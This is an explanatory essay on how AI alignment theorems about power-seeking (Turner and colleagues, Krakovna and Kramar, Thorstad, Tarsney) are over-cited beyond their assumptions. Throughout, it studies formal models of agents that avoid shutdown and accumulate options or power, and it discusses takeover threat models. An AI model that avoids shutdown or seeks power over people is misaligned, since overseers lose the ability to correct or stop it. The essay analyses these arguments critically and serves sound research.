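# How formal alignment theorems came to be cited beyond their assumptions

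## What does it mean to cite a theorem beyond its assumptions?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. In the mathematical part of the field, researchers describe an idealised machine, specify its goal and what it can do, and prove something about how it would behave. A few of these results are now repeated well outside the papers that contain them, usually as slogans that leave out the conditions. One slogan is that AI will seek power. Another is that nobody can control a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human. A third is that capable agents must maximise expected utility, meaning that they act as if they scored every outcome and picked the action with the best probability-weighted average. A fourth is that a machine that is unsure what people want will let them switch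 it off.

The missing conditions matter because a theorem has the form "if A, then C". The proof makes the step from A to C about as certain as anything we know, but it doesn't show that A is true of anything in the world. Anyone who wants to assert C about a real machine also has to show that the machine satisfies A, or comes close enough for C to still hold. That is an empirical claim, which has to be checked by examining the machine.

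*Geometry and Experience* (Einstein, 1921) distinguishes Euclid's theorems from claims about physical objects. When Euclid's geometry is treated purely as a set of axioms, "point" and "straight line" have no fixed meaning, and the theorems follow whatever the terms stand for. Applying the theorems to physical objects such as rulers requires a further assumption, that solid bodies fit together in space the way Euclid's bodies do. With that assumption, geometry becomes a branch of physics and rests on experience like the rest of physics. The assumption can also be false. Einstein argued that rigid bodies in a rotating frame of reference do not obey Euclid's laws, and he credited this line of thought with making general relativity possible. Euclid's theorems still hold, because the axioms alone imply nothing about rigid bodies.

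On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat found an attack implausible because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that a mathematical proof that such a program is "correct" would not prevent this kind of accident. The proof relates the program to its designers' model of the world, and it can be valid even if that model omits the moon. Smith wrote that no theory existed of how the model relates to the world.

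Idealised models can still be useful, and "your model is unrealistic" is a weak objection on its own. Einstein answered the complaint that nature contains no perfectly rigid bodies by saying that we can determine the physical state of a measuring rod accurately enough to let it stand in for a rigid one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes a general version of this reply, which Ronald Laymon worked out in 1991. Conclusions carry over from the ideal case to real ones if real systems behave more and more like the ideal as they come closer to it. A model of a skater on frictionless ice is useful because real ice has little friction, and less friction brings the skater closer to the model. This condition fails in systems that behave differently at the limit than they do at any distance short of it, so the claim that a real system is close enough to the ideal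 also needs support.

### Agents, rewards and policies

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about results, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a person. The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state or, in some versions, to every action. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state.

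A hypothetical cleaning robot can be docked, in the hall, or off. From the dock it can go to the hall or switch off. It can stay in the hall indefinitely, but once off, it stays off. It gets a reward of 1 for every time step in the hall and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, a factor researchers call the discount rate. Going to the hall and staying there is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., which adds up to 9, while switching off is worth 0. An optimal policy is one that gets the highest possible expected reward, so here the optimal policy is to go to the hall and stay there. If the robot instead gets 1 for every time step it is off and 0 otherwise, with nothing else changed, the optimal policy is to switch off at once.

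The optimal policy in that example follows from the definitions by arithmetic, without any training. A trained agent is the product of a learning process, and it need not be optimal for the reward that its developers used. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual process, reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly attempts a task, receives a reward signal for its performance, and gets a small change meant to make it do better. They also describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which help against monsters, and kept picking them up in environments with no monsters, where an optimal policy would not have wasted effort on them.

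Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful. Money is the everyday example, and in the AI debate the usual examples are resources, self-improvement and staying switched on. The thesis doesn't cover every goal, since none of these means is much help to an agent whose goal is to do nothing.

### Four ways to lose the condition

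An over-reading is a citation of a formal result for a claim that the result, with its assumptions included, does not support. The result may still be quoted accurately. Most over-readings come from four changes, and one careless sentence can contain all four.

The simplest way to cite a theorem beyond its assumptions is to drop one of them. This is like concluding that a bridge carries forty tonnes because it carries forty tonnes in still air. An assumption is easiest to drop when it is in the definitions but not in the sentence people quote. "In a finite MDP", for example, sounds like a technicality, but in the basic version it means that the world has a fixed, finite list of states and that the agent always knows which one it is in. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, when discussing their own results on power-seeking, that most real tasks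 are only partially observable.

Small words that set a theorem's scope are also easy to misread, especially "most". Most settings of a combination lock fail to open it, but the owner will probably open it because she doesn't choose a setting at random. Similarly, a theorem about most reward functions counts possible functions and gives no information about which ones developers will write. Bales and colleagues raise a similar worry about instrumental convergence. Safety depends on whether resources and survival are useful for the goals that future systems will actually have. Those goals may not be typical of goals in general, so the thesis could be true without applying to those systems.

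Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the same worry with his own preferences: he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling those values among the outcomes may make robbery the highest-valued one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, the great majority of shuffles favour some crime, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one. A defender of counting arguments can answer that training instils values far less reliably than a human upbringing does. That may be true, but it is a claim about training that the counting does not establish.

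Readers make a similar mistake when they take a proof that no general method exists to mean that a particular case can't be solved. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case. An algorithm may still give the right answer in nearly every case anyone cares about, and the case at hand may be easy to answer.

Sometimes a citation keeps a theorem's conditions but applies its conclusion to a different subject, as in "A perfect player never loses a won position at chess, so this chess program never will." In alignment, such citations usually take a result about optimal policies and apply it to trained systems. Turner and colleagues themselves point out that in complicated environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. The argument that the theorem applies more and more as training pushes systems towards the optimum depends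 on Laymon's condition, so somebody would have to show that the particular behaviour in question grows steadily as the system improves.

The remaining change is to treat a possibility as a forecast, as in *A run of dry summers could empty the reservoir, so the reservoir will run dry.* Thorstad separates three claims about instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would raise the chances of achieving many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. He finds the step from usefulness to pursuit already in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's much-quoted 2012 statement of the thesis, which connects the two with the word "implying". Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample. Money would serve many of his goals, and he very much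 hopes for his monthly pay, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An artificial agent might have no such scruples, but the usefulness of money or power does not settle whether it has them.

### Fair uses, and a test

Many citations that go beyond a theorem are fair. A theorem can motivate research, since an alarming result in a simple model is a reason to check whether real systems behave the same way. It can also illustrate a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses exploratory models, which can offer a proof of principle or an account of how something could possibly happen. Its example is the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, which do not describe any actual population accurately but gave ecologists a starting point for more realistic models. Similarly, a small MDP in which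 a robot with a harmless task does better by avoiding its off switch shows that a robot can have a reason to avoid shutdown without being hostile.

A theorem can also serve as one piece of evidence among others, so long as the writer states the gap between what it proves and what is being argued. Two papers do this without over-reading the formal results. Bales and colleagues cite the power-seeking theorems in a footnote as attempts at formal proof, and say the arguments in their survey aim at plausibility "rather than very high probability or proof". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds his own formal framework and concludes that the claim about power contains at least an element of truth. He warns that it may have limited use for prediction, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its goals.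 He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

To tell fair use from over-reading, write out three things: the theorem with its assumptions, the slogan, and the premise that would carry a reader from one to the other. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, discuss a case from outside alignment that shows how this works. Some courts use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will fail to appear, and the software may come with a mathematical guarantee of fairness. Spelled out:

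- Theorem: if a court uses these thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below a stated percentage.
- Slogan: the software makes the court's decisions fair.
- Missing premise: judges do what the software recommends. (The slogan also assumes that this percentage captures what people mean by fairness, which Selbst and colleagues dispute at length.)

It also matters whether anyone has defended the missing premise. Here the premise is that judges consistently follow the scores, and Selbst and colleagues report that they do not. Even though the mathematics is correct, a judge who follows the scores only some of the time in effect shifts the thresholds, which makes the guarantee much weaker. A judge who is biased in choosing which recommendations to override may leave no guarantee at all.

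A defence of the premise might be an experiment, a philosophical argument, or a further theorem with weaker assumptions, and it can come from someone other than the person who cites the result. Saying that the result ought to generalise does not count as a defence, although it is far better than silence because readers then know where the gap is. Turner and colleagues, for example, write that they expect their key conclusions to hold beyond optimal policies in finite MDPs, but they leave most of the demonstration to future work.

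If a citation fails the test, the citation is flawed, but the slogan it was meant to support may still be true. "AI will seek power" could be true for reasons unrelated to any theorem. For example, Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals, which would explain the behavior without instrumental convergence. Observing real systems could also settle whether the slogan is true. Finding an over-reading exposes a bad argument, but concluding from it that the danger is imaginary would also be an over-reading.

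People have turned four bodies of work into slogans in this way: the theorems on power-seeking, two formal arguments about containing or controlling a superintelligence, the coherence theorems behind the claim about expected utility, and the off-switch game.

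## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

The power-seeking theorems are counting results. Turner and colleagues hold an environment fixed, vary the reward function, and count how many reward functions make one choice better than another. They prove that in environments with a certain symmetry, choices that keep more options open are better under most reward functions. The mathematics is correct, and the core of the proof takes only a few lines. The difficulties are that "power" and "most" have technical meanings here, and that it isn't obvious what one can infer about a trained machine from a count of reward functions.

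### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they draw a reward function at random, work out how well an optimal agent could do from that state, and average over all the possible draws. They call the result POWER, in capitals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over random reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor at the front keeps the sum from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With it, an agent that will collect a reward of r at every future step scores r.

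Suppose a robot has two actions. One leads to state A, where it shuts down for good. The other leads to a hub, from which it must go to B or C and stay there. Let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the model, a robot that is off keeps collecting that state's reward, so the POWER of A is the average of one random number, which is 1/2. A robot at the hub can pick the better of B and C, so the hub's POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. An action seeks power, in the paper's sense, if it leads to a state with more POWER than the alternative does, so going to the hub seeks power.

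The hub has more POWER because a robot there can still choose between two futures, while a robot in A has only one. The calculation does not involve other people, money or weapons.

POWER also depends on the probability distribution over reward functions. If only A ever carries a reward, then A has the highest POWER of any state, although a robot there can do nothing. Turner and colleagues point this out, and they make a claim about most distributions so that their result doesn't depend on choosing one.

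### Most reward functions

Three distinct rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to A, B and C, one to each, in six ways. The robot in this version maximises its long-run average reward, so the rewards for the start and the hub, which it passes through once, make no difference.

| A (shutdown) | B | C | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
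| 5 | 10 | 0 | Go to the hub |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Go to the hub |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Go to the hub |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Go to the hub |

Four of the six arrangements put the best outcome at B or C, and the same is true of any three distinct numbers. (Shuffling the rewards for the start and the hub as well gives 120 arrangements of five distinct rewards, of which 80 favour the hub.)

Mathematicians call the full set of arrangements an orbit. Turner and colleagues say that one choice beats another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, the first choice is strictly better under at least as many arrangements as the second. This claim is strong in that it holds whatever numbers you start with, but it is weaker than it sounds because "at least as many" includes a tie. They prove that the counts differ in at least one orbit when one choice offers strictly more options, but their theorem gives no figure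 like 90%.

The proof exchanges the rewards of A and B. In any arrangement where A is strictly best, this makes B strictly best, so the robot should go to the hub. Different arrangements that favour shutdown always turn into different arrangements that favour the hub, so those favouring shutdown can never outnumber those favouring the hub.

This works only because of how the environment is structured. If you swap the labels A and B, the future "stay in A forever" becomes "stay in B forever", which is one of the futures available from the hub. Turner and colleagues therefore say that the hub's options contain a copy of the options at A. They represent each option as a list of the discounted time a policy spends in each state. To get the policy's value, you multiply each state's entry by its reward and add up the results. For one set of options to contain a copy of another, swapping some pairs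 of states must turn every list in the smaller set into one that exactly matches a list in the larger set.

The paper proves a version of the result that holds at every discount rate, but describes the symmetries it needs as hard to satisfy. Many more environments qualify when the agent maximises average reward, because then only its long-run destinations matter. A corollary is that these agents tend not to end up in any particular state that loops back to itself. Shutdown is such a state, and an agent that enters it can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it altogether. The paper gives the example of a position in *Pac-Man* where going left means immediate death and the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. It keeps the game's rules but discards the usual score, and concludes that most reward functions make it better not to go left.

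Suppose a developer wants the robot to shut down, and assigns 10 to A, 5 to B and 0 to C. The optimal policy is then always to shut down. The theorem is still true, since four of the six arrangements favour the hub, but the developer chose one of the other two. Four out of six is the probability that the robot's reward favours the hub only if each arrangement is equally likely to be chosen. If developers write rewards that favour shutdown 95% of the time, an optimal robot will shut down in 95% of cases.

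Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. That is plausible for complicated tasks, but it is a claim about how well people write reward functions, and permuting rewards can't establish it.

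### Where the symmetry fails

The theorems also don't cover every environment, and the ones they do cover are surprisingly hard to describe in plain words. A critic pressed Turner on this in a long online exchange. One of the critic's examples amounts to a car on a one-way street with five stopping places, the last of which stands for shutdown. At each place the car can stay or drive on. The first place has the most POWER because all five options are still open there. But if the five places have distinct rewards, the best one lies further ahead in four fifths of the possible arrangements of those rewards. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to drive on and lose POWER.

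Turner replied that the example violates a condition of the theorem, which requires that no destination be available both after staying and after driving on. He added, correctly, that his conclusion about shutdown survives, because the last place is best in only a fifth of the arrangements. He agreed that the paper needed to explain the condition better. An appendix to the paper contains a similar warning. In its example, moving to one state gives an agent a POWER of 3/4 and moving to another gives it 2/3. With independent random rewards, however, moving to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time, because that state is a detour for an agent heading to a destination it could reach either way.

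Randomness causes more trouble. In the critic's variant of *Pac-Man*, at least one ghost moves at random, and the ghosts' positions are part of the state. Immediate death still leads to a particular final state with certainty, but no policy that survives the next move is certain to reach any particular final state, because the ghosts' positions are unpredictable. The list for death has a single entry of 1, while every list for survival spreads its weight over several states. No relabelling turns one into the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the January 2023 revision that irregular randomness can make the symmetry hard to satisfy, and they hope later work will handle options that are only "almost similar".

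The conclusion can still hold when a condition fails, and most reward functions may well still favour survival in *Pac-Man* with random ghosts. But randomness can change the count. Suppose a coin flip, rather than the robot, decides between B and C. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, shutdown is better in four of the six arrangements, because a certain 9 beats an even chance of 10 or 0. With rewards of 10, 1 and 0, the hub is better in four of the six. Which choice is better in most arrangements therefore depends on the sizes of the rewards, which didn't matter in the original theorem.

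Turner and his critic also disagreed about a robot in a room with a vase. The critic observed that you can pair every reward function that favours an intact vase with one that favours a broken vase, so most of them can't favour keeping it intact. Turner answered that he had stated the claim too loosely, and meant that most optimal robots won't break the vase *immediately*, since a robot that leaves it intact can still break it later. The critic thought the same pairing defeated the revised claim too, and they did not settle the disagreement.

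The vase matters in this theory because breaking it is irreversible. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. For a patient agent with a discount rate γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Such a robot gains almost no POWER by picking up a tool it can put down again, however useful the tool is. The theorems are therefore most informative about choices an agent can't undo, and shutdown is the clearest example.

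In a more general defence, Turner said he could use the theorems to reason about almost any environment he thought of, apart from known problems such as partial observability. Immediate shutdown automatically meets the condition about separate destinations, because the model assumes that an agent can't do anything else once it is off. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a research tool, but it doesn't help a reader who sees the result cited in passing judge whether the environment in question meets the theorems' conditions.

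### Removing optimality

The theorem's most obvious limit is that it covers only optimal policies. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the argument doesn't require optimality. Swapping A and B works as long as changing the rewards redirects the robot, even if the robot maximises them poorly.

They call this property retargetability. Suppose a decision-making procedure has a setting, such as a reward function, whose parts you can shuffle. The procedure is retargetable from A to the pair B and C if some swap turns every setting that favours A into one that favours the pair. If n different swaps do this, and they always produce distinct and legitimate settings, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour A. The robot example has two such swaps, A with B and A with C, which gives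 the ratio of four to two in the table. With 500 swaps, the ratio would be at least 500 to one. This is more precise than the result from Turner and colleagues, which guaranteed only that at least as many settings favour the hub as the alternative.

Many procedures pass, including a maximiser, a machine that always picks the outcome with the *lowest* reward, and a machine that picks among A, B and C by rolling a die. The die-rolling machine avoids shutdown two times in three, so it counts as tending to seek power, although it has no goal that power could serve. A machine that always goes to A, whatever the rewards, fails.

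The theorem's prediction also depends on what the setting redirects. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player starts on a platform with five possible actions. If four of them are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe, then for most settings a procedure that is retargetable over its next action will choose a fatal one, while a procedure that is retargetable over final outcomes will climb down. The same theorem gives opposite predictions, and which one applies depends on how the system makes its choices. Turner and Tadepalli expect retargeting over outcomes to be more useful in practice, and therefore more worrying.

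To get closer to trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision procedure, with a reward function as input and a policy as output. They then ask whether a different reward would have produced a policy that behaves differently. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of rewards for the items in the game can redirect it to another room. But if an algorithm can explore three more rooms and stays in the first only because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two values will send it out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power. A key part of this inference, which they label as speculation, is that highly capable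 agents may pursue internal goals and that different rewards would instil different ones.

This result answers the objection that real systems aren't optimal, which was a good objection to the earlier theorem. It doesn't address the objection about the developer's choice, because it still concerns most settings and a developer uses only one. If anything, a training process that responds so readily to its reward function gives a competent developer more control over the outcome.

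### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to deal with the developer's choice directly. They start from the fact that training covers only some situations, so several goals can fit everything an agent did there. In the game *CoinRun*, for example, developers reward an agent for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. An agent that has learned to reach the coin behaves the same there as one that has learned to reach the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

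Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action in every training state was optimal. They then place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so their rewards had no effect on training. You can shuffle those rewards and the goal will still fit the training data. The earlier swapping argument therefore applies. If a compatible goal favours shutdown, you can swap the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, and the agent should now avoid shutdown. If n states can play this role, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

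In this model, unlike the earlier one, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for a recurring state repeatedly, so the result requires a high discount rate. A single reward of 10 is worth as much as a reward of 1 at every step when the discount rate is 0.9, but only half as much when the rate is 0.95. The proof also requires that rewards are never negative, because an agent facing endless penalties might do better by shutting down.

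The result rests on explicit assumptions that the agent learns a goal, the states and actions are finite, rewards are nonnegative, the discount rate is high, and no training state is reachable from the new one. It also assumes that the shutdown state is outside the training data. If developers had trained the agent on shutdown, moving the reward for shutdown could conflict with what the agent did in training, and the swap would no longer be guaranteed to give a compatible goal.

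The most important assumption is that training picks a goal *at random* from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar make progress by narrowing this set from all reward functions to those that fit the training data, but they still count every arrangement of rewards within it equally. Their own *CoinRun* example gives some reason to doubt the assumption. A goal drawn at random from the compatible set could attach any reward to the unfamiliar positions, and most such goals would produce strange behaviour. The real agent made an orderly mistake, continuing a simple habit that had worked before. This is only one game with one simple agent, and simple habits can be dangerous too. Still, it suggests that training is more likely to produce some compatible goals than others, and one would need to know which in order to predict how an agent will behave.

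### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to this family of results. One, which he calls designer neutrality, is essentially the problem of the developer's reward. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, so at most they show that those people should apply some judgement.

Another challenge, premise shifting, is about the theorems' conclusion. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown or keep their options open. Turner and colleagues connect the two only by conjecturing that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents in the environment. In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that POWER is the ability to achieve any goal, so an agent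 can seek it to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

Thorstad's "wise fool" challenge is that the models assume an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to describe with basic reinforcement learning. This seems weaker against Turner and colleagues than against some other targets, because an optimal policy is by definition the best possible behaviour, whether simple learning or sophisticated reasoning produced it. The challenge still applies in one respect, which is that a single fixed reward function may be a poor description of what a sophisticated agent cares about. The related challenge of amorality is that the models leave out moral understanding and moral motivation. Thorstad cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. As he recognises, a system can make a moral judgement without being moved by it, and there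 is much less evidence here for moral motivation.

The remaining challenge, threat durability, is that a threat matters little if it has an easy technical fix. A thought experiment in the 2026 paper replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Every state in it stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of the options available anywhere else, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If this would work on real agents, developers can solve the problem by offering them Dreamland. One could answer that it wouldn't work because a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same, but that answer no longer relies on the count of reward functions.

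The same thing happens in the small example. Suppose the modeller splits shutdown into three states, off with a green, amber or red light, and lets the robot choose among them. Three of the five final outcomes are now shutdown, and of the 120 ways to assign five distinct rewards to those outcomes, 72 favour shutting down. The robot and the world are the same as before, and the modeller has only chosen to record the colour of a light. A defender of the theorems can fairly say that no sensible goal depends on the light's colour, whereas many depend on the difference between B and C. I doubt anyone would disagree, but that is a claim about which goals are realistic, and the theorems were supposed to work without one.

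Thorstad's argument about helping or robbing the old lady also applies to shutdown. Most rearrangements of a shutdown-seeking agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, but the model doesn't include training or learning, so we can't use it to judge whether the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad argues that a capable learner with reasonably good training could not easily have ended up with such values, but his argument is informal and doesn't show that training will go well.

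### A more general model

Tarsney is more sympathetic. He agrees that the existing theorems depend on special assumptions about rewards and environments, and he looks for what is true in the idea without them. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each choice leaves the agent with a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can still bring about. The larger this set, the more power the agent has.

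He then asks what an expected utility maximiser with randomly generated goals would choose. Goals count as randomly generated here if rearranging the utilities among the outcomes never changes their probability, every region of possible utilities has positive probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. The answer depends on what "larger" means.

| The more powerful option offers | A random agent chooses it |
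|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, and more | More often than not |
| Every lottery the other option offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | With probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of the other option's lotteries, and more | At least half the time |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | More often than not |

Survival fits the top row quite well. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent could also do nothing, so survival adds options without removing any. Information that an agent can get without giving anything up is similar, because the agent can always ignore it.

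Tarsney proves a negative result for choices that close off some options while opening others, as real choices usually do. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The alternative lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers to rule out the bad one, because success is then certain instead of having an 11/12 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers to raise its probability, since 1/4 is better than 1/9. No ranking of the two options by power can therefore predict which one random agents will choose, because that depends on whether the agents are easy or hard to please.

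The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could get close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected utility maximiser finds such power at least as good as any alternative, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But the agent may not be willing to give up much for it, particularly if its prospects are already good. An agent can also have absolute power without taking anything from others. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

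Tarsney's result is more general than the earlier theorems, but it still assumes expected utility maximisation, which he calls a substantive assumption. He says he offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to randomly generated.

### The missing premise

To apply the theorems to a trained system, one has to assume that the process that gives the system its goals is roughly as likely to produce one permutation of a reward function as another, or at least doesn't strongly favour the permutations under which the system would accept shutdown. This assumption is needed to turn four arrangements out of six into a probability of two thirds, and without it the count has no bearing on what the system will do.

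The theorems are most persuasive in that their premise doesn't have to be exactly true. If 999 arrangements favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours accepting it, training has to favour each accepting arrangement 999 times as heavily as each of the others just to make the odds even, so a small bias towards accepting shutdown won't be enough.

But training often overcomes odds far worse than that. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, nearly all of them gibberish, yet language models reliably produce sentences that make sense. The best reply is that developers train language models on enormous amounts of sensible text, whereas the worry is about choices unlike anything in the training data. Krakovna and Kramar tried to fill this gap by assuming a random draw. The disagreement is therefore about whether good behaviour in familiar situations makes good behaviour in unfamiliar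 ones much more likely, or leaves it mostly to chance.

An argument that cites the theorems must also show that the environment has the right symmetry, or something close enough to it, and that the system either behaves almost optimally for some reward function or comes from a training process that is retargetable over outcomes. It is also unclear whether a reward function correctly describes a trained system's goals. Turner has argued that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming the network's goal. In May 2023 he added a note to his original post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". Finally, the argument must connect POWER, which a robot gains by not being switched off, with power over people.

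Krakovna and Kramar call for work on how likely their assumptions are to hold. To test the random-draw assumption, researchers could train many systems in the same way, give each a choice about shutdown unlike anything in its training, and count how many avoid shutdown.

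## How did titles, abstracts and summaries widen the power-seeking theorems?

Turner and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on power-seeking in December 2019 and the tenth in January 2023. Between those versions, they changed the mathematics, the title and how they described their results. Many people know a paper only from its title, its abstract or someone else's summary, so it matters which of the theorem's conditions each one includes.

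The original title, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, had become *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by 2021. "Policies" is more careful than "agents", because a real agent may not follow an optimal policy. But the new title also dropped "farsighted", the condition that the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. There was some reason to drop it, since the later paper includes a result for every discount rate, although that result needs symmetries that are hard to satisfy.

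Neither title states any condition on the environment, and the remaining words have special meanings. In a 2021 preprint, Turner and colleagues say that optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions. Someone who hasn't seen that definition will think the phrase describes how often something happens, as in "dogs tend to bark". "Seek power" means choosing an action that leads to more POWER, which a robot does by not switching itself off. A title that included the conditions and definitions would be something like *In Finite, Fully Observable Environments With Certain Symmetries, Most Reward Functions Favour Keeping Options Open*. That would be unwieldy, but anyone who cites the paper by its actual title has to get the conditions from somewhere else.

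### From "malign" to a disclaimer

The first version had the strongest language and the fewest warnings, with no disclaimer about what the theorems leave open. In its abstract Turner and colleagues write "We prove", and later they ask whether optimal agents tend to avoid deactivation and answer yes. In the conclusion they call the optimal policies of most real-world reinforcement learning agents "malign". That word goes far beyond the mathematics, because the model contains no people for the agent to harm.

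In a version from 2020 the word in the conclusion is "power-seeking" instead. One of the theorems, they write there, suggests that most reinforcement learning agents acting in the real world have optimal policies that seek power. (Strictly, the policies are "Blackwell optimal", which means that they stay optimal for every discount rate close enough to 1.)

An agent "has" an optimal policy whether or not it follows it, so that sentence describes what would be best under the agent's reward function. A hurried reader will instead take it to mean that most real agents seek power. Even on the careful reading, the theorem covers only finite environments with a particular symmetry, and the word "suggests" is the sentence's only link between those environments and the real world.

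The 2020 version also includes an informal argument about the goals people want machines to pursue, such as making coffee or a vaccine for a deadly virus. Turner and colleagues call these goals representative of tasks people care about. They think seeking power is probably optimal for all of them, since a deactivated agent can't collect any reward for making coffee, and they leave further investigation to future work. This argument is an attempt to supply the premise about developers' choices that the theorem lacks. It's a sensible start, but it rests on a few examples, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

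They then explain that their concern is that most reward functions favour seeking power, not that people will build powerful agents with randomly selected goals. So in the limit of farsightedness and optimality, they argue, we should have a specific reason to think that a given reward function won't lead to a bad outcome. That is a much more modest claim than "malign". It implies that developers should justify their reward functions, which is close to Thorstad's view of what the theorems show.

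The 2020 conclusion still did not state plainly what the theorems fail to prove. By the seventh version, in 2021, Turner and colleagues had added this sentence to the conclusion: "Our results do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." They had also added warnings that many real tasks are partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Someone who stops at the abstract won't see the sentence about what the results do not prove.

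The introduction to the 2021 preprint both cautions readers and encourages them to read more into the result. Turner and colleagues first cite three writers who hypothesised that highly intelligent agents would seek power. They then give an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine given a mathematical problem turns the planet, and everyone on it, into computing resources. Next they cite sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, who argued in 2019 that AI never had to evolve and so did not develop a survival instinct.

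The theorem is a good answer to LeCun and Zador, because an optimal agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any instincts. It gives much less support to Minsky's example. Turner and colleagues connect the mathematics to intelligent machines by calling optimal policies in MDPs a "reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. Anyone who accepts that phrase has accepted that theorems about optimal policies apply to intelligent machines, which is most of what the argument needed to establish. A few lines later, they say they make no claims about when power-seeking by real AI could become plausible, and that they expect their arguments to carry over to learned policies at least conceptually, if not provably.

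### What "most prior beliefs" means

The 2021 preprint's abstract includes a condition that is missing from both titles. Turner and colleagues write that "certain environmental symmetries" are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power, and that these symmetries exist in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. That is accurate, but readers can't tell from "certain" which environments qualify.

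The next sentence in the abstract is harder to interpret. It states that "one should expect" optimal policies to seek power in such environments under "most prior beliefs" about the reward function. A parenthesis adds that this includes the case where the reward function is known.

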